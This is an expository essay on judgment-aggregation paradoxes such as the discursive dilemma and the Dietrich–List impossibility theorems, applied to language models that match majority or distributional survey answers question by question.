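# Aggregation paradoxes in language models that match majority opinion question by question

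## How consistent people can produce contradictory majority answers

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences or opinions into one collective result. Some of its oldest findings are aggregation paradoxes, in which every member of a group meets some standard of good reasoning but the collective result, reached by a rule as ordinary as majority voting, violates it. Judgment aggregation is the branch that deals with yes-or-no opinions on logically connected questions. Its results are relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers can train or test a model to match the majority answer to each question, or the proportions in which people give each answer. The model's *overall position*, meaning its combined answers to all the questions considered, may then be one that no consistent person could hold.

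### The three-judge court

The standard example comes from law. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges in a breach of contract case must decide whether the contract forbade a certain action, whether the defendant took that action, and whether the defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable exactly when the first two answers are both yes. The judges disagree as follows.

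| | Obliged not to? | Did it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority row is inconsistent with it. The two yeses should make the defendant liable, yet the last cell is a no. With the same opinions, the defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability alone, but loses if it counts votes on the two grounds and applies the law to the results. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) prints the court's answer on liability as "Y / N". Kornhauser named this conflict between procedures the *doctrinal paradox* in 1992, and List mentions that an Italian writer, Vacca, published a similar case in 1921.

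Majority voting can still work well on a single question. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, asked why a court of several judges should do better than a court of one, and answered partly with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, and each judge decides independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, then adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right. *Unpacking the Court* compares this to drawing marbles, with replacement, from a bag in which more than half are white. More draws make it more likely that most of the marbles drawn are white. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Contradictions can arise when the court has to answer several questions whose answers constrain one another.

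In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) showed that the puzzle doesn't depend on the law by moving it to a workplace whose employees own the company. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution, and they agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the protection, and a third doubts neither, which produces the same pattern of votes as in the court. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, even without a shared legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" because the group must either follow its votes on the conclusion and contradict the reasons it has endorsed, or follow its votes on the reasons and possibly adopt a conclusion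 that most of its members reject.

He also gave an example that uses "or" in place of "and". An appellant deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore reject each ground, but two favour a retrial because they each accept one ground.

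The term *discursive dilemma* now refers to any case where consistent individuals produce inconsistent majority answers. List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) formalized the problem and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting.

### An example with three statements about farming

A made-up population will serve from here on. Its members consider three statements:

- p: factory farming causes animals severe suffering;
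- q: causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong;
- r: factory farming is wrong.

We assume everyone agrees that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. This is artificial, since real people might also object to factory farming because of pollution or antibiotics. The assumption links r to p and q, as the law of contract linked the judges' verdict to their findings.

| Share of population | p | q | r |
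|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | No | No |
| 30% | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (70%) | Yes (60%) | No (70%) |

The last row shows the *issue-by-issue majority*, which takes the answer most people give to each question separately. (Legal writers have used "issue-by-issue voting" differently, for a vote on the grounds from which the court then deduces its verdict.) Most people think factory farming causes severe suffering, and most think causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong, but most also think factory farming is not wrong.

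Each person's views are consistent. The 70% who reject r fall into two groups: 40% of the population believe the suffering happens but do not think it wrong to cause it, and 30% think it would be wrong but do not believe it happens. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post that summarises Pettit's argument, objected on these grounds that there is no paradox, because each question has a different majority and there is no such thing as "the" majority.

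The objection is right as a diagnosis, and it agrees with Pettit's account of the mechanism. He says the "and" version arises when a majority supports each premise but only a minority supports all of them. In the farming example, that minority is 30%. But the objection shows only that no person has contradicted himself, so it does not resolve the contradiction when one speaker has to give all the answers.

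Pettit treats electorates and organised groups differently. He grants that an electorate may be too large and disorganised to reason as one body, and that consistency in each voter may then be all anyone can ask. With a committee, a political party or a government that gives reasons for its decisions, others need to be able to take its statements at face value and hold it to them later. He calls a group "unconversable" if they cannot. A language model looks more like the committee in this respect, since a single user can ask it about p, q and r in turn and will take the replies as coming from one source.

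The same commenter's simpler remedy was to ask people about r if r is what matters. That works for a court whose only task is to announce a verdict, but not for a speaker who must also give the reasons or who cannot choose which of the three questions comes up.

### Why two statements are not enough

A *minimally inconsistent set* is a set of statements that cannot all be true, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. In the farming example, the set is {p, q, not-r}. Dropping p leaves q and not-r, the view that causing the suffering would be wrong but that factory farming is not wrong, which 30% of the population hold. Dropping q leaves p and not-r, which the 40% accept. Dropping not-r leaves p and q, which the other 30% accept along with r.

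List explains that majorities can be inconsistent on any subject whenever the statements under consideration and their negations include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more. No outside rule has to link the statements. In his example, a government votes on three statements: the country can afford a budget deficit; if it can afford one, it should spend more on health care; and it should spend more on health care. A third of the members accept all three, a third accept only that the deficit is affordable, and a third accept only the conditional. Majorities therefore accept the first two statements but reject the third, which follows from them.

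It takes at least three statements for consistent people to produce contradictory majority answers, because two statements that contradict each other cannot both win a majority. Any two majorities of the same population share at least one member, just as two groups of 51 drawn from the same 100 people must overlap. If both statements had a majority, that shared member would accept both and so be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that everyone is consistent.

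With three statements, any two of the majorities still overlap, but no single person has to belong to all three. A consistent person can accept at most two of the statements p, q and not-r, so a hundred consistent people can give at most 200 acceptances, which is more than the 153 needed for three bare majorities. The farming population reaches that maximum, with 70 acceptances for p, 60 for q and 70 for not-r. Two contradictory statements can't both win majorities this way, because a hundred consistent people can give them at most 100 acceptances in total, and two bare majorities need 102.

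*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows exactly when this can happen. Grandi defines a paradox as a voting rule, a set of ballots, and a constraint that every ballot satisfies but the outcome violates. He proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a paradox exactly when the constraint can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two of the questions. "Nobody may accept both of these proposals" can be written this way, but "r if and only if p and q" cannot, because it forbids accepting p and q while rejecting r, and no set of two-question conditions captures that.

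His proof shows how to construct the paradox from a minimally inconsistent set of three answers, meaning that the three answers can't all be accepted together, but any two can. Each of three voters accepts this set with a different answer reversed. Each voter's position is consistent, because the conflict requires all three original answers. But on every question, two of the three voters give the original answer, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. Applied to p, q and not-r, this construction produces the three groups in the farming example.

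### Three ways for a model to mirror the population

A developer who wants a model to reflect this population could mean that it should match either of two descriptions of the same people. The *marginal distribution* for a question is the share of people giving each answer to that question taken alone. Here it is 70% yes and 30% no for p, 60% yes and 40% no for q, and 30% yes and 70% no for r. The *joint distribution* is the share of people holding each combination of answers. Here it is 30%, 40% and 30% for the three positions in the table, and zero for every other combination.

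The shares of people who accept p and q do not determine whether the majority position is consistent. Consider a second population in which 60% accept p, q and r, 10% accept only p, and 30% accept none of them. As before, 70% accept p and 60% accept q. But here largely the same people accept both, so a majority also accepts r, and the majority position is consistent. This population meets a general condition that List describes. If people can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it, then the majority's answers match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. The groups in the first population cannot be lined up this way.

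*Majority matching* means answering each question with the most common answer in a population. For the first population, a model that does this always answers yes to p, yes to q and no to r. Better training data or a more faithful fit would not remove the contradiction, because a perfect fit produces it.

*Distribution matching* means giving the possible answers to each question in the same proportions as a population does. Such a model answers yes to p in 70% of conversations, yes to q in 60% and yes to r in 30%. If each question is asked in a fresh conversation, no answer can influence another. The three answers are then independent, and the probability of any combination is the product of the shares for its answers.

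| p | q | r | Share of people | Share of separate draws | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | 12.6% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 40% | 19.6% | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 30% | 12.6% | Yes |
| No | No | No | 0% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0% | 29.4% | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0% | 8.4% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0% | 5.4% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 0% | 3.6% | No |

A draw is contradictory if it contains p and q without r, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294, or if it contains r but not both p and q, which has probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.174. In total, 46.8% of the draws are contradictory, although everyone in the population is consistent. This model would still get full marks on a test that scores each question separately.

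The figure depends on the draws being independent. If a model answers all three questions in one conversation, its later answers can follow from its earlier ones, and the rate of contradiction may be much lower. The rate falls to zero if the model draws from the joint distribution, which amounts to picking one person at random and giving all of that person's answers. Drawing each answer separately produces the same proportions on each question, so the two methods match the survey results equally well, and only a test that looks at combinations of answers can distinguish them.

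The remaining option is for the model to report the percentages: 70% of people accept p, 60% accept q and 30% accept r. These numbers are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and the rule that ties r to p and q. List states the general result that if each person assigns coherent probabilities to a set of statements, any weighted average of those assignments is also coherent. In this example, if each yes counts as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, every person's number for r equals their number for "p and q", so the averages are also equal, and both are 0.30. The same argument works for people with intermediate degrees of confidence. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) contrasts this with the impossibility results for yes-or-no judgments, since probabilities on connected issues can be averaged without making any one person a dictator.

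Somebody who knows only that 70% accept p and 60% accept q might wrongly multiply the two and conclude that 42% accept both. The true share is 30%, because in this population the people who accept p are less likely than the others to accept q. Another commenter on the forum post, who recommended probabilities over votes, made the general point that an average of products usually differs from a product of averages.

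Percentages also describe only what people think, and someone who asks whether factory farming is wrong may want an answer to that question. Once a model rounds each percentage to yes or no, 70% and 60% become yeses, 30% becomes a no, and the contradiction returns. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study this conversion of many people's probabilities into plain collective beliefs. They recognize why groups want it (a jury has to return a verdict, however confident it is), but they prove that for sufficiently interconnected statements, no method that handles each statement separately can guarantee complete and consistent beliefs while also respecting unanimous certainty.

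Even a single person can end up with contradictory beliefs at this step. In the lottery paradox, which Wang and Kim mention as a known drawback of plain beliefs, one person considers a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and a single winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If the person believes whatever is at least 95% likely, he believes of every ticket that it will lose, and he also believes that one of them will win. These beliefs contradict each other, even though his probabilities are coherent, because he turned the probabilities into beliefs one at a time.

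### Contradictory positions and positions that nobody holds

The table of separate draws shows two kinds of failure. In 46.8% of draws, the model's overall position is contradictory. In another 8.4%, the model answers no to all three questions, denying that factory farming causes severe suffering, that causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong, and that factory farming is wrong. This view is consistent, but it is an *unheld position*, meaning an overall position, consistent or not, that no member of the population holds.

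As Grandi points out, when every individual is consistent, no one holds a contradictory position. Majority voting can also produce a consistent position that no one holds, when people vote on several questions at once and the winning combination is a ballot that no voter cast. Counting both kinds, 55.2% of the separate draws match no one.

The two failures call for different checks. Detecting a contradiction takes only logic, once the links between the statements are known. Checking whether anybody holds a position requires the joint distribution of answers, which a survey published as one percentage per question does not supply. The failures also differ in severity. A contradictory position includes at least one falsehood whatever the facts are, and List notes that inconsistent judgments cannot guide action. A consistent position that nobody holds might be a decent compromise, or even true,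 but it undermines the claim that the model speaks for the people whose answers it matched.

Reversing any one of the majority answers in the farming example removes the contradiction. Reversing the answer on p gives the view of one 30% group, reversing q gives the view of the 40% group, and reversing r gives the view of the other 30% group. But each reversal overrules a majority (70% on p, 60% on q and 70% on r), and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

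## An expert panel: why other issue-by-issue rules also fail

Majority voting produced a contradiction in the farming example, and other rules that take questions one at a time can fail in the same way. When the answers are numbers, two natural rules are to take the average or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size). Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, apply both to three experts' estimates of a country's productivity, employment and GDP for a future year. The experts agree that GDP equals productivity (output per worker) multiplied by employment (the number of workers). The last column below shows this product for each row.

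| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Output per worker × workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's figures satisfy the equation, but neither the medians nor the averages do. The median GDP is 144 billion euros higher than the other two medians imply, and the average GDP is about 74 billion lower than the other two averages imply.

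The median row combines expert 3's first two figures with expert 1's third. The averages fail because expert 2 gives the lowest productivity and the highest employment, which makes the average of the three products smaller than the product of the averages. Averages would have satisfied an equation that only adds, such as total employment equals public plus private employment. Averaged probabilities stayed coherent in the farming example because the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the situations in which it is true.

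Dietrich and List's second example has yes-or-no answers. The experts judge p, "if p then q", and q, where p means that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will exceed 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2050, and q means that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free that year. As in List's budget example, one expert accepts all three, one accepts only p, and one accepts only "if p then q", so majorities accept p and "if p then q" but reject q. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the median of the three votes is the majority answer. Majority voting on yes-or-no questions is therefore a case of the median rule, and the two examples show the same failure.

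### List and Pettit's theorem

The theorem in *Aggregating sets of judgments* concerns two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule that turns their judgments into the group's:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual positions, as long as each person's position is rational.
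- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people trade positions with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it depends on this in the same way for every statement.

A person's or group's position is rational if it is complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any statement under consideration that follows from the others it accepts). The theorem is that no rule satisfying the three conditions always gives the group a rational position.

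The proof starts with three people. One accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P, Q, and the negation of "P and Q" then have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, and then P by deductive closure, although it has rejected P. Adding pairs of people with opposite positions extends the argument to larger odd groups. In an even group, half can accept "P and Q" while half reject it, and the rule must then accept both the statement and its negation or neither.

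List and Pettit concede that systematicity is demanding. It would require a rule to treat the factual claim that factory farming causes severe suffering the same way as the moral claim that causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong. Someone could reasonably want a stricter standard for accepting one than the other.

### Dietrich and List's theorem

The 2026 theorem drops the requirement that every question follow the same rule, and it allows numerical answers. It applies to any problem with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more answers. The GDP problem has one: an output of 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the three together are not. Dietrich and List set six conditions:

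- Universality: the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual positions.
- Collective rationality: the group's position is always consistent.
- Anonymity: the rule treats people equally.
- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group divides into two camps, each united behind one overall position. If a camp wins with one of the positions, it must also win when the camps trade positions.
- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question.
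- Reinforcement monotonicity: if one more person adopts the position the group already has, the group's position does not change.

No rule meets all six conditions (Theorem 1). The median rule meets all but collective rationality. The average also violates reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose half the group answers 10 and half answers 20, so the average is 15. If someone then changes their answer from 10 to 15, the average rises.

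We can see the conflict by giving three people the earlier farming statements, where r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

1. Suppose the rule gives the group some position. By reinforcement monotonicity, everyone can switch to that position one at a time without changing the result, so a unanimous group gets it. Pairwise neutrality, with the whole group as one camp, extends this to every other consistent position.
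2. By independence and anonymity, the group's answer to each question depends only on the number of people who say yes to it.
3. Let some people accept all three statements and the rest accept only p. Everyone accepts p, so the group does too, and consistency requires it to give q and r the same answer. Since q and r received the same number of yeses, the rule must count votes on them in the same way. The same reasoning with p and q exchanged shows that it counts votes on p in this way too.
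4. By pairwise neutrality, two people against one must win whichever position they support, or lose whichever they support. So the rule follows either the majority on every question or the minority on every question.
5. Now let one person accept all three statements, one only p, and one only q. The majority answers are yes, yes and no, and the minority answers are no, no and yes. Both sets are contradictory.

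The same argument works for larger odd groups. An even group can split equally, and then no answer is neutral.

A method for training a language model on survey answers is also such a rule, since it turns a population's answers into the model's. It satisfies independence if it fits each answer only to people's answers to that question. If it also treats people and positions evenly, it breaks collective rationality for some populations. A method that makes the model's answers consistent with one another breaks independence, because the model's answer about r will depend partly on what people think about p and q. Dietrich and List find independence one of the easier conditions to question. They ask why a panel's GDP figure should not depend on its members' views on productivity and employment, which seem relevant to it.

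### Restricting the population or favouring an answer

A rule can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the other conditions. Without universality, the median rule gives consistent answers if, for any two people, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. This requirement is stricter than List's condition that people can be lined up, and the farming population fails even List's condition.

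Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), describe a different restriction. Majorities are consistent if every minimally inconsistent set contains two statements that nobody accepts together. Each farming group accepts a different pair from p, q and not-r, so the contradiction could not arise if any one of the groups were missing. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring people's views close enough together for majority voting to work, but a developer with a finished survey has to work with the positions people already hold. Almost any position has a few supporters in a large population, and Grossi and Pigozzi report research on elections in which voters' preferences systematically violated such restrictions. Majorities can still be consistent when these conditions fail, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

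A rule that gives up anonymity can make one person a dictator, and the group's judgments are then consistent because they all come from that person. List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement in which an authority steps in only when the group's judgments conflict, and its decisions may be open to appeal. A developer who decides by hand which majority to overrule acts as this kind of authority.

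Pairwise neutrality is a less obvious condition to give up. Suppose a model says yes only to statements that everyone accepts and no to the rest. Its answers to the farming statements are always consistent, because everyone accepts r exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q. The rule also meets the other five conditions. But a single dissenter makes the model say no, and in the 30/40/30 population it would say no to all three statements, a position nobody in that population holds.

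Whether the rule is consistent depends on how the statements are connected. None of the three climate statements has the support of all three experts, so the rule rejects p, "if p then q", and q. In the logic Dietrich and List use, rejecting the conditional means accepting p and rejecting q, so the group contradicts itself about p. In *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* (2007), Dietrich and List worked out which thresholds guarantee a rational result when each statement can have its own threshold.

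### Asking less of the group's position

A supermajority rule accepts a statement only if the share of people who accept it exceeds a fixed threshold above one half. It can leave a question open by accepting neither the statement nor its negation. Grossi and Pigozzi explain that if the largest minimally inconsistent set contains k statements, the rule is always consistent with a threshold of (k − 1)/k.

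To see why, suppose the rule accepted a contradictory set of statements. That set would contain a minimally inconsistent subset of at most k statements, each accepted by more than (k − 1)/k of the population. Fewer than 1/k of the people would leave out any given statement, so fewer than k × 1/k, or 100%, would leave out one or more. Somebody would therefore accept them all, which no consistent person can do. The share has to exceed (k − 1)/k, not just equal it, because in the three-judge court exactly two thirds accept each statement in a contradictory set.

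For the farming statements k is 3, so a statement needs more than two thirds support. The rule accepts p and not-r, which have 70% each, and leaves q open because 60% accept it and 40% reject it. *Aggregating sets of judgments* used the total number of questions as k, so its threshold can be much stricter than Grossi and Pigozzi's. If a survey has twenty questions but no minimally inconsistent set contains more than three answers, their version lowers the threshold from 95% to two thirds. Larger minimally inconsistent sets raise it towards unanimity.

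A model that accepts p and not-r can't leave q open once it reasons from its own answers, because p and q together would make r true. It has to reject q, against a 60% majority, and it ends up with the position of the 40% group. *Aggregating sets of judgments* includes the option of adding whatever follows from the accepted statements. The enlarged position stays consistent, but the rule no longer treats all statements alike.

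Grossi and Pigozzi report that, under some mild further conditions, keeping both independence and deductive closure on sufficiently connected questions leads to oligarchy, where the group accepts only what every member of a fixed set of people accepts. The only oligarchy that treats everyone equally includes the whole population. It would leave every farming question open, since no statement or negation has everyone's support.

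Grossi and Pigozzi describe a proposal to relax consistency and require only that no other set of answers is certain to contain fewer errors. Majority answers always pass this weaker test. In the farming example, they contain exactly one error if any of the three groups is right, and two if all three statements are false. No other set can do better in every case, because it would have to match all three groups perfectly. Majority matching is therefore defensible if the aim is to limit errors on separate questions, but less so for a model whose users draw conclusions from several of its answers together.

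In *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, Porello (2017) suggests judging individuals by ordinary logic but the group by a weaker logic in which majority results are consistent. The candidates include linear logic, which tracks how often an argument uses each premise, and relevant logic, which requires premises to bear on the conclusion. These systems distinguish kinds of "and" that ordinary logic treats as equivalent. A language model that was consistent only in the weaker logic could still mislead users, because most would apply ordinary logic to what they read.

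### Choosing a whole position

Giving up independence lets a rule compare whole positions instead of separate answers. The simplest such rule is the global plurality rule, which selects the overall position that the most people hold. In the farming population, it selects the position of the 40% who accept p and reject q and r. The result is consistent, but it overrules the 60% who accept q.

Global plurality also depends on which other questions are in the survey. Suppose we add a question about closing zoos, on which the 40% group divides equally while each of the 30% groups is united. Each half of the divided group has only 20%, so the two 30% groups now hold the most common overall positions. The rule's answer about farming would then change because of people's views on zoos. In a survey with many questions, no two people might give the same set of answers, and every overall position would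 tie.

A distance-based rule takes partial agreement into account by choosing the consistent position with the smallest total distance from everyone's positions. A common measure, the Hamming distance, is the number of questions on which two positions differ. The table gives the distance from each possible farming position to each group's position, and the total weighted by the groups' shares.

| Candidate position | From the 30% who accept p, q and r | From the 40% who accept only p | From the 30% who accept only q | Weighted total |
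|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept p, q and r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Accept only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | **1.2** |
| Accept only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Accept none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The rule selects the 40% group's position, which differs from people's own positions on an average of 1.2 questions. The majority answers would average 1.0, but they contradict each other, and the rule considers only consistent positions. Its choice overrules the 60% majority on q and keeps both 70% majorities, so the rule gives a reason to reverse one particular answer, which consistency alone could not. The zoo question doesn't affect the choice, because people's views on zoos add the same amount to the total disagreement for every farming position.

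This rule can produce a tie. Grossi and Pigozzi apply it to the three-judge court, where each judge's position has a total distance of 4 and rejecting everything has a total of 5. The three judges' positions tie for the lowest total, so a further rule is needed to determine whether the defendant is liable.

The Hamming distance can also count one disagreement twice. If two people both accept p but disagree about q, they must also disagree about r. Duddy and Piggins, whose objection Grossi and Pigozzi report, propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one position into the other. Changing one's mind about q, and about r as a result, would then count once. The totals in the farming example become 0.7 for accepting all three statements, 0.9 for accepting only p, 1.1 for accepting only q, and 1.3 for accepting none. Accepting all three, the position of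 a 30% group, now wins, and the answer to whether factory farming is wrong changes from no to yes. Both measures are reasonable ways to look for the position closest to the population, but a developer has to choose between them.

These calculations also become difficult when there are many questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations of answers, and the rule has to find the consistent ones and compare them. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the amount of computation required a strong shortcoming of judgment aggregation, though she notes that people have found ways to speed up other computationally demanding problems in logic.

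A simpler approach is to answer the questions in sequence, following the majority on each one unless earlier answers already force a different answer. Voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion is one version. In the farming example, the order p, q, r leads to accepting all three statements. Starting with r and then p leads to accepting only p, while r and then q leads to accepting only q. The order therefore determines which group's views the model adopts. If a chatbot applied this rule within a conversation, the user would set the order by choosing what to ask. Each conversation would be consistent, but two users could get opposite answers about whether factory farming is wrong.

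### Manipulation and accuracy

Dietrich and List give another reason to want independence. They call a rule manipulable if a person who disagrees with the group's answer to some question can move it towards their own by misreporting their views. Averages are easy to manipulate. Expert 3 believes GDP will be 2,756 billion euros, and the panel's average is about 3,016 billion. Expert 3 could bring the average to exactly 2,756 billion by reporting 1,975 billion, but the median would stay at 2,900 billion.

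According to Theorem 2 of the 2026 paper, a rule that accepts every combination of consistent positions can prevent manipulation only if it satisfies both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Together with the first theorem, this means that any rule that is universal, collectively rational, anonymous and pairwise neutral can be manipulated when the questions are connected in the way described. Global plurality and distance-based rules gain consistency by giving up independence, so they can be manipulated too.

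In the farming population, for example, the 30% who accept only q might care more about that principle than about the other two questions. If more than a third of them claimed to accept all three statements, that position would overtake the 40% group's under both global plurality and the Hamming distance. They would get the answer they want on q, but also a yes to r, which they reject. Dietrich and List's definition concerns one person acting alone, who can change the result when two positions are nearly tied. Dietrich and List add that people may not use such opportunities, because doing so requires information about others' views and a willingness to be untruthful. Survey respondents would also need to know that their answers will shape a model.

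Reporting percentages does not remove this problem. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves a similar result for rules that combine people's probabilities. If the rule is to average them, for example, someone who is 70% sure of a statement can raise the average by claiming to be certain.

When the questions have true answers, the rules also differ in how well they find them. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton published about 800 guesses of an ox's weight from visitors to an agricultural fair. The median was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few absurd guesses could have ruined the average but not the median. Dietrich and List generalize Condorcet's theorem to explain this success. Suppose people judge independently and are equally reliable, and each has less than a 50% chance of guessing too high and less than a 50%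 chance of guessing too low. As the group grows, the median's chance of being exactly right rises toward 100%.

If these assumptions hold for every question, contradictions become rare in large groups, because the median answers approach the truth and the truth is consistent. A distance-based rule using the Hamming distance would do equally well on yes-or-no questions, since it selects the majority answers whenever they are consistent. Global plurality can fail. Suppose all three farming statements are false, and 45% of people accept only p, 35% accept only q, and 20% accept none. The majority is right on every question, but global plurality selects the 45% group's position, which is wrong about p.

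Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic. People share evidence and talk to one another, and the same misleading report can push most of them in the same direction. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that people tend to be competent, meaning that their chance of being right is at least as likely to exceed one half by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more accurate with the median rule, but their chance of being correct usually stays below 100%, because everyone may be facing misleading evidence. A contradiction that persists among millions of respondents is a sign of this kind of shared error on at least one question, and surveying more people would not remove it.

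## Ballots with many questions: how often the paradox occurs

The farming majorities contradict each other because a rule ties r to p and q. Even when no rule connects the questions, majority voting can produce a position that no voter holds. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) considers a referendum on three propositions, which voters can answer with eight combinations of yes and no. When officials count each proposition separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for.

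In an example from a draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 13 voters choose between Democrats and Republicans for three offices. The table below restates their choices as yes (Y) or no (N) votes on three proposals.

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| YYY | 1 |
| YYN, YNY, NYY | 1 each |
| YNN, NYN, NNY | 3 each |
| NNN | 0 |

Six people vote yes on the first proposal (three with the ballot YNN, and one each with YYY, YYN and YNY), and seven vote no. The count is the same for the other two proposals, so all three fail by 7 votes to 6. The outcome is NNN, the only combination that nobody chose.

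The example needs 13 voters because NNN must get fewer votes than every other combination. If other combinations can also get no votes, three voters are enough. With the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, each proposal passes by 2 to 1, though nobody voted for all three.

### Where the winning combination gets its support

NNN wins because nine of the 13 voters agree with it on two of the three proposals. Brams and colleagues measure this indirect support with a points system. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every question on which they agree and subtracts one for every question on which they differ. They prove that the combination that wins question by question always has the highest total.

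In the example, NNN gains 9 points from the nine voters who differ from it on one proposal. It loses 3 points from the three who differ on two and another 3 from the YYY voter, for a total of 3. Three voters chose YNN, but its total is 1. Ranking combinations by these points is the same as ranking them by Hamming distance.

Brams and colleagues warn that, although NNN is nobody's first choice, most voters would not necessarily prefer a more popular combination to it. That depends on how voters rank the combinations they did not choose, which ballots don't record. A voter who wants exactly one of the three proposals to pass, and doesn't much mind which, might consider NNN the worst result. Grandi mentions work by Lacy and Niou in which the winning combination would lose a head-to-head vote against every other combination.

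NNN is also consistent in itself, since a town can refuse to build a park, a library and a swimming pool. But if the proposals are three ways of repairing a dangerous bridge, and everyone agrees that the town must adopt at least one, the outcome violates this requirement even though all 13 ballots meet it. Grandi gives a similar example with the three-voter ballots, in which the budget covers only two projects. Each voter stays within the budget by approving two, but the majorities approve all three.

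He also points out that for any outcome that matches none of the ballots, we can find a rule that every ballot satisfies and the outcome breaks. In the extreme case, the rule is that the outcome must match one of the ballots. But breaking a rule counts as a contradiction only if people actually accept that rule.

With only two questions and no abstentions, the combination of winning answers can't be the least common. If yes wins both votes, for example, more people must have voted yes twice than no twice. It can still be the third most common of the four combinations, as it was in the US House of Representatives in 1993. Bills on the budget and on the North American Free Trade Agreement both passed, but only 18% of members voted for both. 36% voted for the trade agreement alone, 32% for the budget alone, and 14% for neither.

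### The California ballot of November 1990

Brams and colleagues found a full case of the paradox in California's November 1990 election, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions on subjects such as education, the environment and term limits. They used images of about 1.8 million ballots cast in Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions passed and 17 failed. Nobody in the county voted on the winning side of all 28.

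Brams and colleagues call this "no great surprise". Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions have about 268 million combinations of answers, so over 99% of the combinations must have received no votes. Even if 60% of voters had chosen the winning side on each proposition, and had decided each one independently, we would expect only about one ballot in 1.6 million to match the whole outcome. Abstentions made a match even less likely, because between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters abstained on each proposition and a single abstention stopped a ballot from matching.

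The most common ballots were simple ones. About 1.75% of voters abstained on everything and 1.72% voted no on everything. The ballot recommended by the *Los Angeles Times* was the fifth most common, cast by 0.29% of voters.

A language model that gives the majority answer to every question in a long survey will usually give a set of answers that no respondent gave, for the same reason. This tells us little about the model, because most people's own answers to a long survey may also match nobody else's. A few related questions make a better test. Three of the California propositions were environmental bond issues, and the winning combination was to approve the first and third but reject the second. A voter could consistently choose this combination, for example by thinking the second bond a poor use of money, but fewer than 6% did, which put it fifth out of eight. Another 26% voted for all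 three bonds, and 25% voted against all three.

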